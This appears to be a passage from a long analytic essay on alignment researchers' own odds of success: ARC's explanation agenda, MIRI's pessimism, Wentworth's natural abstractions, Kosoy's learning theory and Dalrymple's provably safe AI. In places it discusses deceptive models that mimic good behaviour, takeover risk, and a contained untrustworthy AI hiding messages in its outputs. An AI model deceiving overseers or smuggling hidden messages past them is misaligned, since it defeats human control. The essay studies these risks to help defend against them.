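2. The methods also work on models trained on real-world data. This requires separating what a model has learned about the world from how it computes with what it has learned.
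3. The explanations produce estimates of the quality ARC is aiming for. They must also answer questions that sampling can't, if the answers ought to be straightforward for anyone who understood the model.

All three must hold before broadly superhuman AI makes ARC's researchers obsolete. Winer's account from two months earlier divides the plan into five parts and shows how far ARC had got.

| Part of the plan | Progress by June 2026, according to Winer | Part of the 10 percent? |
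|---|---|---|
| Estimators that match or beat sampling | They exist for some random networks, and ARC still learns important lessons from each new design | Yes |
| Finding structure in trained weights and turning it into advice | ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case | Yes |
| Handling real-world data | ARC has spent very little time on it but can now state specific technical questions | Yes |
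| Deciding what behaviour to train for | The most neglected part, and ARC won't be able to test techniques for years | No |
| Detecting good results that a model reached for the wrong reasons | Mostly on hold, because nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture | No |

The last two rows contain much of the original problem. Detecting results reached for the wrong reasons was supposed to reveal the photograph in front of the camera, but Winer now lists it as optional. He can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic. The 10 percent is therefore not the probability that ARC solves the eliciting latent knowledge problem it posed in 2021.

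Christiano still intends to return to that problem. For now ARC studies computations, where it can define exactly what it wants to explain. It would then move on to things that people can observe. The hardest stage is referring to something like the diamond itself, which has no good mathematical definition. Christiano would like to define it as whatever causes certain patterns in the observations. He says he has ideas about why this should work, but not a complete account.

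Some of his readers thought the harder problem lies outside the model. One pointed out that whether an employee has carried out a manager's wishes depends on what the manager meant, whether the manager was mistaken, and who else the employee's actions affected. A perfect explanation of the employee's brain wouldn't answer these questions. The reader accepted that explanations could help with narrower ones, such as whether a system had concealed information.

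This objection affects Christiano's further claim that success would cut the risk of a takeover "by a lot", but not the 10 percent, since none of the three conditions requires ARC to define good behaviour. He is confident of the claim after thinking about alignment for a very long time, but grants that it shouldn't be obvious to others. In a reply to an earlier critic, he wrote that ARC's methods would help to align AI built in the current way, but wouldn't guarantee that the systems this AI goes on to build would be aligned too.

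### From 10 percent to a 2 percent cut in risk

Christiano estimates that ARC's work will remove about 2 percent of the takeover risk, taking it from 20 percent to 19.6. This estimate should count only the chance of success that ARC's present work adds, since other people might find the same methods anyway or ARC might find them later. It could therefore be lower than the full 10 percent chance of success would suggest. If success halved the risk, for example, that full chance would cut the risk by 5 percent, from 20 percent to 19. Christiano doesn't say how large he thinks the added chance is or how much risk success would remove, but several combinations give his estimate.

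| Chance of success added by ARC's work | Cut in takeover risk if it succeeds | Overall cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 20% | 2% |
| 4 points | 50% | 2% |
| 2.5 points | 80% | 2% |

In the middle row, success would remove 10 of the 20 points of risk, and 4 percent of 10 points is 0.4 points. All three rows are illustrations, and they leave out the "other smaller paths to impact" that Christiano includes in his total. If those paths supplied a quarter of the benefit, the middle row would need an added chance of 3 points rather than 4.

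He thinks work done now adds to the chance of success because a theory that was ready before a crisis would be worth more than one started during it. If existing methods fail, he expects people to gain months or years by slowing down, but probably fewer than four years. Emergencies would take up much of their attention during that time, and AI might still be poor at conceptual research.

The 2 percent cut would come from just one small organisation. If twenty projects each removed 2 percent of the remaining risk, together they would remove about a third of it. Christiano defends ARC in a similar way, arguing that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising, some would succeed and the risk would fall greatly.

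ARC's research is a backup plan, so its value also depends on how likely other methods are to fail. Christiano puts the chance that existing methods "break down" before AI is broadly superhuman at 20 to 30 percent. When a reader objected that current models are already misaligned, he explained that by "break down" he meant that developers can no longer use a method to get competitive work out of an AI without the AI taking over.

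This is close to his estimate of takeover risk, but he says the resemblance is partly a coincidence. A takeover could happen even if existing methods are good enough, because developers could apply them badly. If the methods fail, people could still avoid a takeover by finding another approach or agreeing not to build AI they can't control. Suppose the methods fail in 25 percent of possible futures and half of those end in a takeover, which contributes 12.5 percentage points of risk. If a takeover also happens in 10 percent of the other futures, that adds 7.5 points, for a total of 20. If ARC's success helped only where existing methods fail, it would have to prevent four-fifths of the takeovers there to halve the total risk (0.8 × 12.5 = 10). That would be demanding, since developers would still have to put ARC's theory of explanations into practice.

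In this example, ARC does nothing about the 7.5 points that come from carelessness or haste. Christiano considers this one of the main arguments against working on a project like his. Existing methods can probably work in principle, so a talented researcher might do more good by helping developers apply them properly.

The reader who had raised the objection was much more pessimistic. He argued that most of what is called alignment is ordinary training on examples of good behaviour, and that no current technique has a realistic chance of working on far more capable systems. Someone who shares this view should value ARC more than Christiano does. If existing methods break down in 80 percent of futures and the other numbers in the example stay the same, the total risk is 42 percent, and the same 4 points of added success reduce it by about 1.3 points, three times as much as before. But the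 pessimist might also give ARC much lower odds.

Another reader pointed out that compact explanations of how an AI does something could help people build more efficient AI. That would remove some of the benefit, and the calculation above doesn't account for it.

### A former colleague's doubts

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) gives the most detailed criticism from someone who has worked on the plan. Matolcsi was a researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left "very skeptical" that the plan would work. He admits that he never fully understood the thinking of Christiano and his colleague Mark Xu, so an objection he found unanswerable may have had an answer. ARC supported his decision to publish.

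Matolcsi worried mainly about facts that have no explanation inside the model. For example, a language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" simply because that is the man's name. An explanation of the model has to assume many such facts. But it might then also assume that the model behaves well whenever anyone asks it to. Researchers need to explain that behavior, because a deceptive model would show the same pattern.

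He also doubted that an automatic search could decide what was worth explaining. Training can ignore anything that doesn't improve the model's performance. A search for explanations would have to pick out a hidden plan to deceive from countless other details that, like the plan, had no effect on performance.

Jacob Hilton, now ARC's vice-president of research, largely agreed that the plan was daunting. He put his hopes in a more limited goal, a theory of informal arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. He expected such a theory to be useful for something even if the full plan changed. Matolcsi replied that even this goal would run into the problem of unexplained facts. After talking it over with others, Hilton conceded that no realistic use of the theory in alignment could avoid that problem.

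Christiano returned to the discussion in 2026 and said that ARC now had much clearer answers. In 2025 ARC had been willing to accept some facts about pure computation without explanation, such as that a queen is worth nine pawns, but it no longer is. Its methods should be able to work out from the program and the rules how much less likely a chess model is to win after losing its queen, more accurately than by playing a batch of games. The methods may assume only facts about the outside world, and should prefer simple ones. For example, the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model. The claim that the model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC's methods should search for something simpler that implies it.

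In theory, this answers much of the objection. ARC now has a rule for what it must explain, and an estimator with more computing time can work through unimportant details without needing an explanation for each. ARC still has to choose which facts about the world to include, and Christiano says this part has had less attention. He also concedes that the changes make the agenda look "a lot more ambitious", because they move the difficulty to the early steps. Matolcsi said he was too far out of touch with the research to respond.

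His complaint that the goal was vague has therefore become much weaker since 2025, but his complaint that it was too ambitious has become stronger. He did think ARC's work had a decent chance of producing some useful practical technique along the way. That would presumably count among Christiano's smaller paths to impact, and wouldn't count towards the 10 percent.

### Whether the number has moved, and when ARC might know

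Christiano can't have given odds for quite the same event before 2025, because his conditions for success depend on the standard of accuracy that ARC adopted that year. Any probability he gave around the time of the 2021 report or the prize contest would have been about a method for getting honest answers in the worst case, so comparing it with the 10 percent wouldn't show whether he had become more hopeful.

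His view of the deadline has changed even since August. In September 2026 Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. He added that these numbers were his personal beliefs and didn't come from a model that could give precise or stable estimates. In November he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of a takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". This could still fit his earlier 4 percent, which is closer to 10 than to 1 by ratio. But he also gave perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano's reasons included the hundreds of mathematical results that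 OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

If he expected more time than this in August, the 10 percent may already be too high. Suppose he assumed then that ARC had five years, with about a 2 percent chance of success in each. If there is now a one in three chance that it has only one year instead of five, the total falls to about 7 percent. But AI that can produce hundreds of mathematical results in a month should be unusually helpful to ARC, whose unsolved problems are largely mathematical, so its chance of success could have risen or fallen overall.

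This forecast may get an early test. Christiano wrote in August that if ARC is going to fail, there is "a significant probability" that it will find out within 6 to 12 months, or between February and August 2027. Most of that period comes after the prediction market on ARC's research closes.

One result to watch for is an explanation of the networks in AlgZoo, ARC's collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. These networks are hundreds of millions of times smaller than a model with a trillion parameters. Christiano says ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining these would be "a huge milestone". One reader said he had already calculated the accuracy of a 432-parameter AlgZoo network exactly from its weights. But ARC needs an automatic method that can handle increasingly large networks, and Christiano is prepared to abandon any method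 that doesn't scale as well as training does.

A harder test would be to explain the small network that the chess program Stockfish uses to judge positions, which Christiano thinks would be perhaps halfway to explaining a large language model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also invited outsiders to improve its estimates for random networks, in a contest run with the platform AIcrowd. Better estimates would be encouraging but would leave the problem of trained networks open. Winer is watching for simple examples in which ARC can find a trained structure and make full use of it, and he writes that continued failure to produce any "will be a huge red flag".

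If August 2027 arrives without a clear failure, the odds of success should rise, but only moderately. Suppose the agenda has a 90 percent chance of failing, and half of those failures would become obvious within the year. Ruling those out leaves 45 points of probability for failure and 10 for success, so the chance of success rises from 10 percent to about 18. If only 30 percent of failures would become obvious that soon, it rises to about 14. Both results assume that ARC would recognise a failure and say so publicly, and that the deadline hasn't already passed.

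## What agent foundations researchers have said about their own chances

Researchers in agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they reason, have expressed their expectations in very different ways. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named a probability of success that would be too low to justify a long project. He put his own estimate above that but didn't say by how much. Wentworth gave better than even odds of success in 2021 and has reported on his progress since. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, is fairly optimistic about finding a solution but much less sure of finding it in time.

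### The problem of trusting a successor

Suppose an AI can design a better version of itself. Before switching the new version on, it needs some assurance that its successor will pursue the same goals. It can't check every decision in advance, because the successor is useful precisely when it finds plans the original couldn't. So it needs a general reason to trust the successor.

MIRI studied this problem with agents that act only on proofs. The first agent takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. Its successor follows the same rule, also using T. The first agent could try to show that the successor's actions will be safe by arguing that the successor acts only when T proves an action safe, and that whatever T proves is true.

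The trouble is the claim that whatever T proves is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem about every consistent or inconsistent system of this kind that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic:

If T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T proves S.

If an agent could use its proof system T to prove "if T proves this action safe, then it is safe" for every action, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove that every action is safe, even detonating a bomb. So an agent with a reliable proof system can't prove that the system is reliable, and can't give blanket approval to a successor that uses it. It can approve a successor with a weaker system, but that successor can approve only a weaker one still, so each generation can prove less than the last.

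Yudkowsky called this the Löbian obstacle. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager Is Even Worse*, he gives work on it as an example of time that might turn out to have been well spent. He was also looking for a probabilistic version, in which an agent decides whether to trust an improved set of estimates. That would be closer to real AI, which acts without waiting for proofs. Even so, a solution would be a theorem about idealised agents and wouldn't show how to give a neural network good goals, so a researcher could reasonably expect to overcome the obstacle and still doubt that MIRI would solve alignment.

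### Yudkowsky's refusal to argue from tiny odds

Critics sometimes accused MIRI of relying on Pascal's wager, multiplying a tiny chance of success by the value of humanity's whole future. Yudkowsky rejected that reasoning. He thought anyone who planned a life around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff was almost certain to fail.

Yudkowsky also thought that people who reject long shots are tempted to make the odds look longer than they are. His example was Fermi's estimate of a 10 percent chance of a nuclear chain reaction, which Yudkowsky considered too low. No known physics counted against a chain reaction, and proving it impossible would have required a new discovery. Yudkowsky suspected that Fermi would have said 1 percent if he had foreseen his colleague's objection that 10 percent is not remote. He advised taking the evidence at face value and not lowering the estimate merely because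 few people ever affect the fate of the world.

In a comment headed *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*, Yudkowsky promised to distance MIRI from any argument that gave its kind of research no more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the world. He said he doesn't take on long projects at such odds, though he sometimes avoids dangers that unlikely. His critic had pointed to a talk about the value of this research, so Yudkowsky commented on each of the talk's four estimates.

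| Step in the talk | Estimate | Yudkowsky's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Someone eventually builds AI | 80% | Seems low |
| AI without safeguards kills everyone | 80% | Seems low |
| People manage to build safeguards | 40% | "No comment" |
| Current work is the reason they manage | 30% | Arguably too low |
| All four multiplied | 7% | Not necessarily his view, but not Pascal's wager |

The four estimates (80, 80, 30 and 40 percent) multiply to about 7.7 percent. Yudkowsky compared a 7 percent chance of a large payoff to the odds on which sensible people start internet companies. The 40 percent is the closest the exchange comes to stated odds of solving the problem, and it is the one estimate he declined to discuss. He didn't offer replacements for the others, but raising both 80s to 95 percent and the 30 to 60 percent would have made the product about 22 percent.

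The critic objected most to the 30 percent. He argued that, for a donor choosing where to give, this figure has to be the chance that humanity survives if MIRI gets the money and dies if it doesn't. He thought this very unlikely for an organisation with no impressive record in other work. Yudkowsky replied that hardly anyone had been working on the problem, so whoever solved it would probably owe something to MIRI. That is a weaker claim than the donor needs, because a later team could owe something to MIRI and still have succeeded without it. Replacing the 30 percent with 1 percent would lower the overall probability to about 1 in 400, which is still above the 1 in 2,000 that Yudkowsky refused to defend.

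In *Pascal's Muggle*, from May 2013, he explained why he expected better odds. People living just before AI transforms the world should have many chances to affect an enormous future, so they don't need to pursue those with a tiny probability of success. He also considered the objection that being so important would be an extraordinary coincidence. About 100 billion people have ever lived, and he supposed for illustration that the future could contain 10^80 centuries of life. On those figures, the prior probability of being among the few who decide its fate is around 10^-68. But overcoming a prior that small takes only about 226 bits of evidence, and a person's eyes send the brain about a million bits a second.

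This is a good reply to someone who says that nobody could be in a position to matter so much. It doesn't help us estimate whether a particular line of research will work, because what a person can see around them isn't evidence about whether MIRI can solve its mathematical problems.

### MIRI gives up on its research succeeding in time

By April 2022 Yudkowsky no longer expected anyone to succeed. He announced a "Death with Dignity" strategy for MIRI, writing that it was obvious humanity wouldn't solve alignment "or even try very hard". He argued that since survival was "unattainable", people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He wrote that MIRI "didn't solve AGI alignment and at least knows that it didn't". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can.

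He was just as harsh about other programmes. He said Christiano's schemes had "no chance" of working before Google DeepMind destroyed the world, and that interpretability research, at its current pace, would at best let someone at DeepMind give a highly speculative warning. ARC has changed its agenda since then, so this "no chance" and Christiano's 10 percent refer to slightly different events, but the gap between them is too wide for that to explain much of it.

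The announcement came out on April Fools' Day, so some of the wording may be theatrical, but MIRI's later actions suggest that the pessimism was real. In 2013 Yudkowsky had said that anyone whose best project had only a tiny chance of success should look for a better one or start one. MIRI did something like this in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, which said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on. One aim was to make an international agreement between major governments more likely.

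Kosoy, whose research MIRI has supported, told Will Petillo in an interview that MIRI had turned to policy because its leaders believed dangerous AI would arrive before anyone could develop the theory. By her account, MIRI's pessimism is largely about how little time is left. Someone who expected dangerous AI to take much longer could accept all of MIRI's mathematical findings and still think the research worth doing. Pessimism about research also strengthens the case for the policy work that MIRI now asks people to support.

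MIRI's new strategy has no better track record to judge it by. One reader of the 2024 update asked how confident MIRI was that an organisation built for foundational research could make a difference in policy. Another worried that the push towards policy, and a "miasma of generalized hopelessness", would discourage people from developing their own research ideas. A commenter in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* conceded that past work did little to help outsiders evaluate future projects, because MIRI intended to try things it had never tried. The nearest precedent was a book and its publicity, which had also been new to the organisation.

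### How Wentworth arrived at better than even

Wentworth was working on the same broad subject as MIRI when he published *The Plan*, four months before Yudkowsky's announcement. He was optimistic despite a median AGI timeline of 10 to 15 years, which he called a gut estimate based on how much the previous decade had surprised him.

In 2021, he expected the field to change completely within about five years. He thought researchers didn't yet know which questions to ask or which tools would answer them. He expected that by about the end of 2026 they would have a general roadmap and a set of tools, or at least he would, even if nobody else adopted them. After that, he thought, experiments would give clear answers and progress would be much faster. He based this estimate on "eyeballing the current rate of progress" and a feeling for how close the existing ideas were.

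The most important of those ideas was *natural abstraction*. In a box of gas, each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about where they are going, so an observer can soon make useful predictions only from the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. This is true of a person, an alien or a superintelligence, so all three have reason to describe the gas in the same terms. Wentworth hoped that much of the world was like this. If it is, an AI's internal concepts should often match human ones, and researchers could learn to find them.

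He described two routes to the change he expected, and said that his odds also included variations on them and entirely different paths:

- A method for measuring abstractions, which he compared to the invention of the thermometer. Researchers could use it to ask whether a trained network has a concept of a tree or of human values.
- *Selection theorems*, which would prove what kinds of internal structure training and evolution tend to produce. For example, both seem to produce systems made of fairly separate modules, but nobody has a good general proof of why.

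Having several routes makes success more likely, but abstraction and selection theorems aren't independent routes. Wentworth called abstraction the main foundational piece and planned to work on selection theorems after it. For example, if two routes each have a 40 percent chance of working and are independent, the chance that at least one works is 64 percent. If the second can work only when the first does, the chance is still 40 percent.

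A year later Wentworth explained that his better-than-even odds had included an allowance for delays. Simply extrapolating his progress, he had privately expected the plan to take about 8 years, roughly 3 for the core theory and 5 for making it work in practice, with a good deal of overlap. An 8-year plan can run 2 years over and still meet a 10-year deadline, or 7 years over and still meet a 15-year one. Better-than-even odds follow naturally from those numbers if the plan is going to work at all. If there were a 20 percent chance that it would never work, the chance of finishing on time when it did work would have to be more than 62.5 percent for the overall odds to be better than even (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5).

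Sceptics asked why Wentworth expected to move so much faster than MIRI. He answered that MIRI had chosen its questions with a particular kind of AI in mind. Someone designing an AI with guarantees might start with an agent that searches for proofs, he argued, but nobody trying to understand how a bacterium makes decisions would. He expected a general theory to be easier to find than MIRI's narrower one, because biology, economics and machine learning could all supply data. He granted that his criticism didn't apply to everyone at MIRI, which he still considered the best organisation at this sort of work.

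This is a reason to think MIRI's slow progress is a poor base rate for Wentworth's, but it doesn't provide a better one. Biologists and economists have long had much of the same data without finding a general theory of agents, although few of them were looking for one.

### What happened to the plan

In December 2022 Wentworth was slightly more optimistic than a year earlier. He thought progress matched his 8-year estimate, which left 7 years to go. His theory had advanced faster than he expected and its practical use slightly more slowly. He noted that this can be a warning sign that a theory is losing touch with reality, but thought the difference was too small to worry about yet.

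The practical work had missed its first target. In 2021 he had hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding natural abstractions ready to demonstrate by mid-2022, but he said this "basically didn't happen". An attempt to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells on a grid, mostly failed, though a more limited version worked quite well in a network that generates images. He had also spent much of the year attending conferences and training new researchers.

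His idea of success changed too. His 2021 plan was to build an AI that correctly learned human values and acted on them. By the end of 2022 he no longer assumed that this should be the first target. He had become more interested in *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, though he wasn't yet convinced that it was a single coherent concept. He wanted to find out which targets an AI could naturally represent, and then choose among them. If one of these is an easier target than human values, his odds should have gone up even without any progress on the theory.

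By 2023, John Wentworth's plan was to understand abstraction well enough to read an AI's internal concepts reliably, find a suitable target among them, and point the AI's planning at it. He called the last step "retargeting the search".

In the same year Wentworth repeated his estimate of roughly 10 percent for *alignment by default*, the hope that AI will learn human-like concepts by itself and that developers can then get good behaviour with ordinary rewards and some trial and error. The estimate is for what might happen without his research, though readers could easily mistake it for new odds on his plan. Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance of much the same event at 70 percent. A low chance of alignment by default makes Wentworth's plan more valuable if it works.

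At the end of 2024, he wrote that earlier that year he and his collaborator David Lorell had estimated they would need to be three to four times as productive to feel roughly on track. At their actual pace, the work would take 30 to 40 years if being on track meant finishing in ten, or 15 to 20 if it meant finishing in five. Both ranges are more than twice the 7 years he had expected in 2022.

His estimate of how much time was left had split into two scenarios. He thought the excitement about OpenAI's new reasoning models, o1 and o3, was probably overblown. In that case, he expected another "AI winter", a collapse of interest and investment, within the next year or so, and AGI in about ten years. If the excitement was justified, AI might be able to improve itself in 2 to 3 years. A good outcome would then probably require people to hand much of alignment research to AI, and the main limit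 would be how well people understood the problem.

At the end of 2025 Wentworth and Lorell described their main result so far, a theory of *natural latents*. A natural latent is a quantity that accounts for what different parts of a system have in common, and that an observer can work out from any one of several parts. In a gas, for example, an observer who knows the temperature can learn nothing more about one region by studying a distant one, and can measure that temperature with a thermometer in either region. Wentworth and Lorell thought there was a reasonable case that this theory was the only rigorous foothold anyone had on the core problem.

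They had started looking for the next one and didn't know what it would look like. One approach is to study physical systems, as in the gas example, and ask what makes some descriptions better than others. The other is to train different networks on real-world data and look for common patterns in how they represent it. They had made more progress on the first approach and described the second as wide open.

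### The five-year expectation in December 2026

The five years Wentworth gave the field have now passed. His dated expectations, and what came of them, were as follows.

| Expectation | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient algorithms for finding abstractions in simulations | Mid-2022 | Missed |
| Core theory of agents, after about 3 years' work | Around the end of 2024 | One main piece in place by the end of 2025 |
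| Alignment researchers mostly work on decoding networks' internal language (40% chance, given in December 2022) | End of 2024 | Interpretability grew, but the field didn't unite around it |
| A general roadmap and set of tools | Around December 2026 | Still looking for the next foothold at the end of 2025 |
| The whole plan, on his private estimate | Around the end of 2029 | Three to four times too slow in 2024 |

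Wentworth gave the forecast in the third row less than even odds, so its failure matters little. The five-year change in the fourth row matters most, because he called it a "crucial load-bearing part" of his reasoning. Unless he and Lorell made a breakthrough during 2026, that change hasn't happened, even in the weaker form in which only he had the roadmap. Natural latents are a real mathematical tool, but he and Lorell don't have a roadmap, because they don't know what their next result will look like.

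The shorter of Wentworth's two scenarios from 2024 now looks much closer to the truth, which would leave him less time for his research. No AI winter came, and Christiano now thinks superintelligence could arrive within a year.

Even odds over 12.5 years, the middle of Wentworth's range, correspond to a constant yearly chance of roughly 5.4 percent, or about a 15 percent chance of success within three years and 10 percent within two. These short-term figures are probably too high, because the plan requires basic theory that is still missing, which makes success less likely next year than in ten years' time. On the other hand, AI that is good at mathematics could speed up the theory a great deal, and Wentworth always intended to build something from the best understanding available if time ran short. His better-than-even odds are best read as a 2021 forecast that depended on a deadline and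 a rate of progress that no longer hold.

### Objections to the research

Some critics doubt that Wentworth is close to a theory of concepts. One accused him of jumping from a few examples to a very general theory, when he should have studied many particular concepts and generalised slowly. For instance, this critic thought natural latents lumped together individual objects, such as one tree, and categories, such as trees in general. Another critic compared looking for the formula for good concepts to looking for the formula for a strong economy. He guessed that about 10,000 people in history had contributed as much to the understanding of concepts as Wentworth and Lorell, and that most of the work remained. The first critic disputed that number, but if it is even roughly right, one or two more footholds won't be enough.

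Researchers also disagree about whether human values are natural abstractions. Any observer may need the concept of temperature, but the concepts of love and humour may depend on having a human mind. If so, an AI could understand the physical world in familiar terms but have no simple concept of what people want. In 2022, a reader raised the related worry that safety might depend on borderline cases even if the AI has roughly the right concepts. The reply was that a concept is more like a cluster of examples, with a centre and a spread, than a category with a sharp boundary. The reader answered that much of the danger lies at the edges of the clusters. This seems right for an AI that searches hard for unusual plans, because those plans are the most likely to involve borderline cases.

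The last step is to point the AI's planning at a chosen target. One critic argued that values are spread untidily across a mind, so giving a mind precise new ones might be about as hard as writing a new mind from scratch. He imagined editing a person's brain to make them spend decades pursuing some strange goal. The person would probably notice something was wrong, or drift back to what they cared about before.

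Another researcher replied that people can easily plan for goals they don't have. Someone who is asked how they would rob a bank can plan it about as well as they plan for their own goals, which suggests that the ability to plan is largely separate from the goals it serves. After some hours of thought, the critic became somewhat more hopeful about redirecting a mind towards a well-defined research problem. He remained doubtful about redirecting one towards human values, because that change would have to last through everything the AI later became.

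If the first of these objections is right, the theory will take much longer than Wentworth expected. If either of the others is right, he could complete the theory on time and still not have an aligned AI.

### Kosoy's optimism without a number

Kosoy's programme has the same broad aim as Wentworth's but starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating its observations, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI. Kosoy wants to fix this and its other defects to develop a theory that applies to real agents, then use that theory to design an AI that provably learns what its user values.

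Two of her examples show why guarantees are hard to get. In the first, an agent must choose between two buttons. One leads permanently to a good outcome and the other permanently to a bad one, and the agent can't tell which is which. No learning method is guaranteed to do well, because a wrong choice can't be undone. In the second, the agent gets a reward only after entering a password of 30 binary digits. This world has simple rules and no irreversible mistakes, but learning the password will take the agent about 537 million guesses on average (2^29).

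Kosoy has proved that an agent can avoid fatal mistakes if it can hand decisions over to a person. The agent takes only actions that it is fairly confident the person might take, and it asks for help less often as it learns. The proof assumes that the person never makes a fatal mistake and at least sometimes chooses the best action. Those are strong assumptions about people. Kosoy's method is to solve a simplified problem first and then weaken the assumptions one at a time.

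In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy wrote that she was "fairly optimistic" that the programme would lead to a solution to alignment, but that it was much harder to say whether the solution would arrive in time. She gave no probability for either. She was optimistic because progress had been good for the hours put in, and nothing so far had cast doubt on the whole project. But most of the work remained to be done. She had more well-defined problems than competent researchers to work on them, and planned to recruit more researchers.

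She distinguished between solving the problem and solving it in time, while Wentworth gave a single figure that doesn't separate the two. Their optimism is therefore hard to compare, since she may have been as hopeful as he was about the theory but less hopeful about meeting the deadline. A reviewer of her agenda made the same distinction, guessing that some version of her proposed design could become a provably aligned AI "given enough time", subject to assumptions about human psychology.

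When Petillo asked why anyone should work on theory now, Kosoy said that developers can measure how existing AI behaves, but can't safely extend the trend to much more capable systems unless they know what causes it. She compared this to climate science, where physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet, so scientists can predict temperatures that nobody has yet observed. She said that people have something more like a correlation for AI, without the physics to explain it. She argued that trial and error can fix a chatbot that gives offensive answers, but doesn't work if the first serious error kills everyone.

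She also described three ways in which her theory could be useful:

- Researchers might develop a theory of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, and combine it with hers to establish whether existing kinds of system are safe.
- They might use her theory to build a new kind of AI that they understand from the start.
- They might prove that a simplified algorithm is safe and design practical systems by analogy with it, as engineers have already done with some learning algorithms.

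The second approach would have to compete with deep learning, which already works extremely well. The third approach needs the least new theory but gives the weakest assurance, because a practical system could differ from the simplified one in a way that matters.

Kosoy told Petillo that she was less pessimistic than people at MIRI only because she thought there was more time. She expected dangerous AI to be several decades away and called forecasts of ten years or less "a little extreme". Her timeline is much harder to believe in December 2026 than when she gave it. She has continued her research, announcing new papers on learning and decision theory in April and June 2025, but most of the programme's work remains, and finishing it would take either those decades or a great deal of help from AI. Her other answer to people who expect dangerous AI sooner is that governments might delay it.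 She thinks a delay would only provide more time, and that developing the theory would still be the most important way to use it.

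## What advocates of provable safety have said about their own chances

Like Kosoy, David Dalrymple has been hopeful about his research but seems never to have given odds that it will succeed. He has named the hypotheses that his plan for provably safe AI depends on, and in 2022 he expected the work to take 5 to 10 years. In a July 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he said the plan was still technically feasible, but he thought it would have had to be ready by then to keep extremely dangerous AI from being deployed.

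Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, published the plan in December 2022 as *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He then joined the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British body that funds high-risk research, and set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the plan.

### How the design works

The clearest account of the original plan comes from Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, which Dalrymple proofread in 2023. People who wanted an AI to control a power grid, for example, would go through these steps:

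1. They write a mathematical world model of the grid. Language models draft it from scientific papers, and people check it line by line.
2. They write a safety specification in the same formal language. It might require the chance of a major blackout to stay below one in a million per year. Other language models search for situations that satisfy the rules but would still make people unhappy.
3. They train an AI inside the world model to run the grid well.
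4. They look for a proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right. Finding the proof may take enormous amounts of computation, but a small, trusted program can check it.
5. They examine the AI with ordinary safety tests and then switch it on for a limited time.

Dalrymple originally wanted to use a model of the whole world to prove that a powerful AI wouldn't itself cause a catastrophe. The AI would be powerful enough to end the period in which somebody might build a catastrophic system. Kolly and Segerie compare the world model to a cross between Google Earth and a couple of video games, built with knowledge from about 2 million scientific papers.

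Scientists disagree about many things, so the world model would include competing theories, and the proof would have to hold under the most pessimistic one. If three theories put the yearly chance of a blackout at one, two and five in a million, the AI would fail the test above, even though two of the theories put the chance at two in a million or less. The mathematics for this is infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy helped to develop for reasoning about uncertainty that can't be reduced to a single probability.

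By 2026 Dalrymple was describing a more modest arrangement, in which people treat a powerful AI "kind of like uranium", keeping it in a secure container and taking out only finished products, such as a piece of software, that come with proofs. An untrustworthy AI might still hide a message in a product's design. To prevent this, people would add requirements, perhaps 50 in order of priority, until one design satisfied them better than any other. The AI could then supply that design or refuse, but it couldn't add anything else. Dalrymple guesses that tasks with a unique answer of this kind produce 5 to 12 percent of GDP. This is an estimate of how much work the method could do, not of its odds of success.

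### What the proof doesn't cover

A proof of this kind shows that a disaster is unlikely "if science is true", as Dalrymple puts it. Suppose the proof limits the chance of disaster to one in a million. If there's a 2 percent chance that the world model leaves out something important, and a 10 percent chance of disaster when it does, the real risk is about 0.2 percent, which is 2,000 times the proved limit, and a better proof wouldn't reduce it.

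The specification can also be incomplete. Dalrymple gives the example of an automated factory that people have verified will make only protective masks and not drones. If the specification doesn't mention toxic fumes, the factory could poison its neighbours without violating it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann accepts that as proofs get longer, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and that people will have to audit these carefully.

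Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, told Dalrymple that world models had always seemed to him to move the uncertainty from one place to another. Dalrymple replied that the uncertainty is smaller in the new place. Good scientific theories are simple, he said, while good engineering designs, such as a computer chip with billions of components, are too complicated for anyone to follow. People could therefore let an AI produce an incomprehensible design with an incomprehensible proof, as long as the proof rests on theories they can just about understand. The argument is strong when applied to power lines and aircraft, whose physics scientists know very well, but much weaker for anything that depends on how people behave, since nobody has simple, accurate laws for that.

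### The four hypotheses

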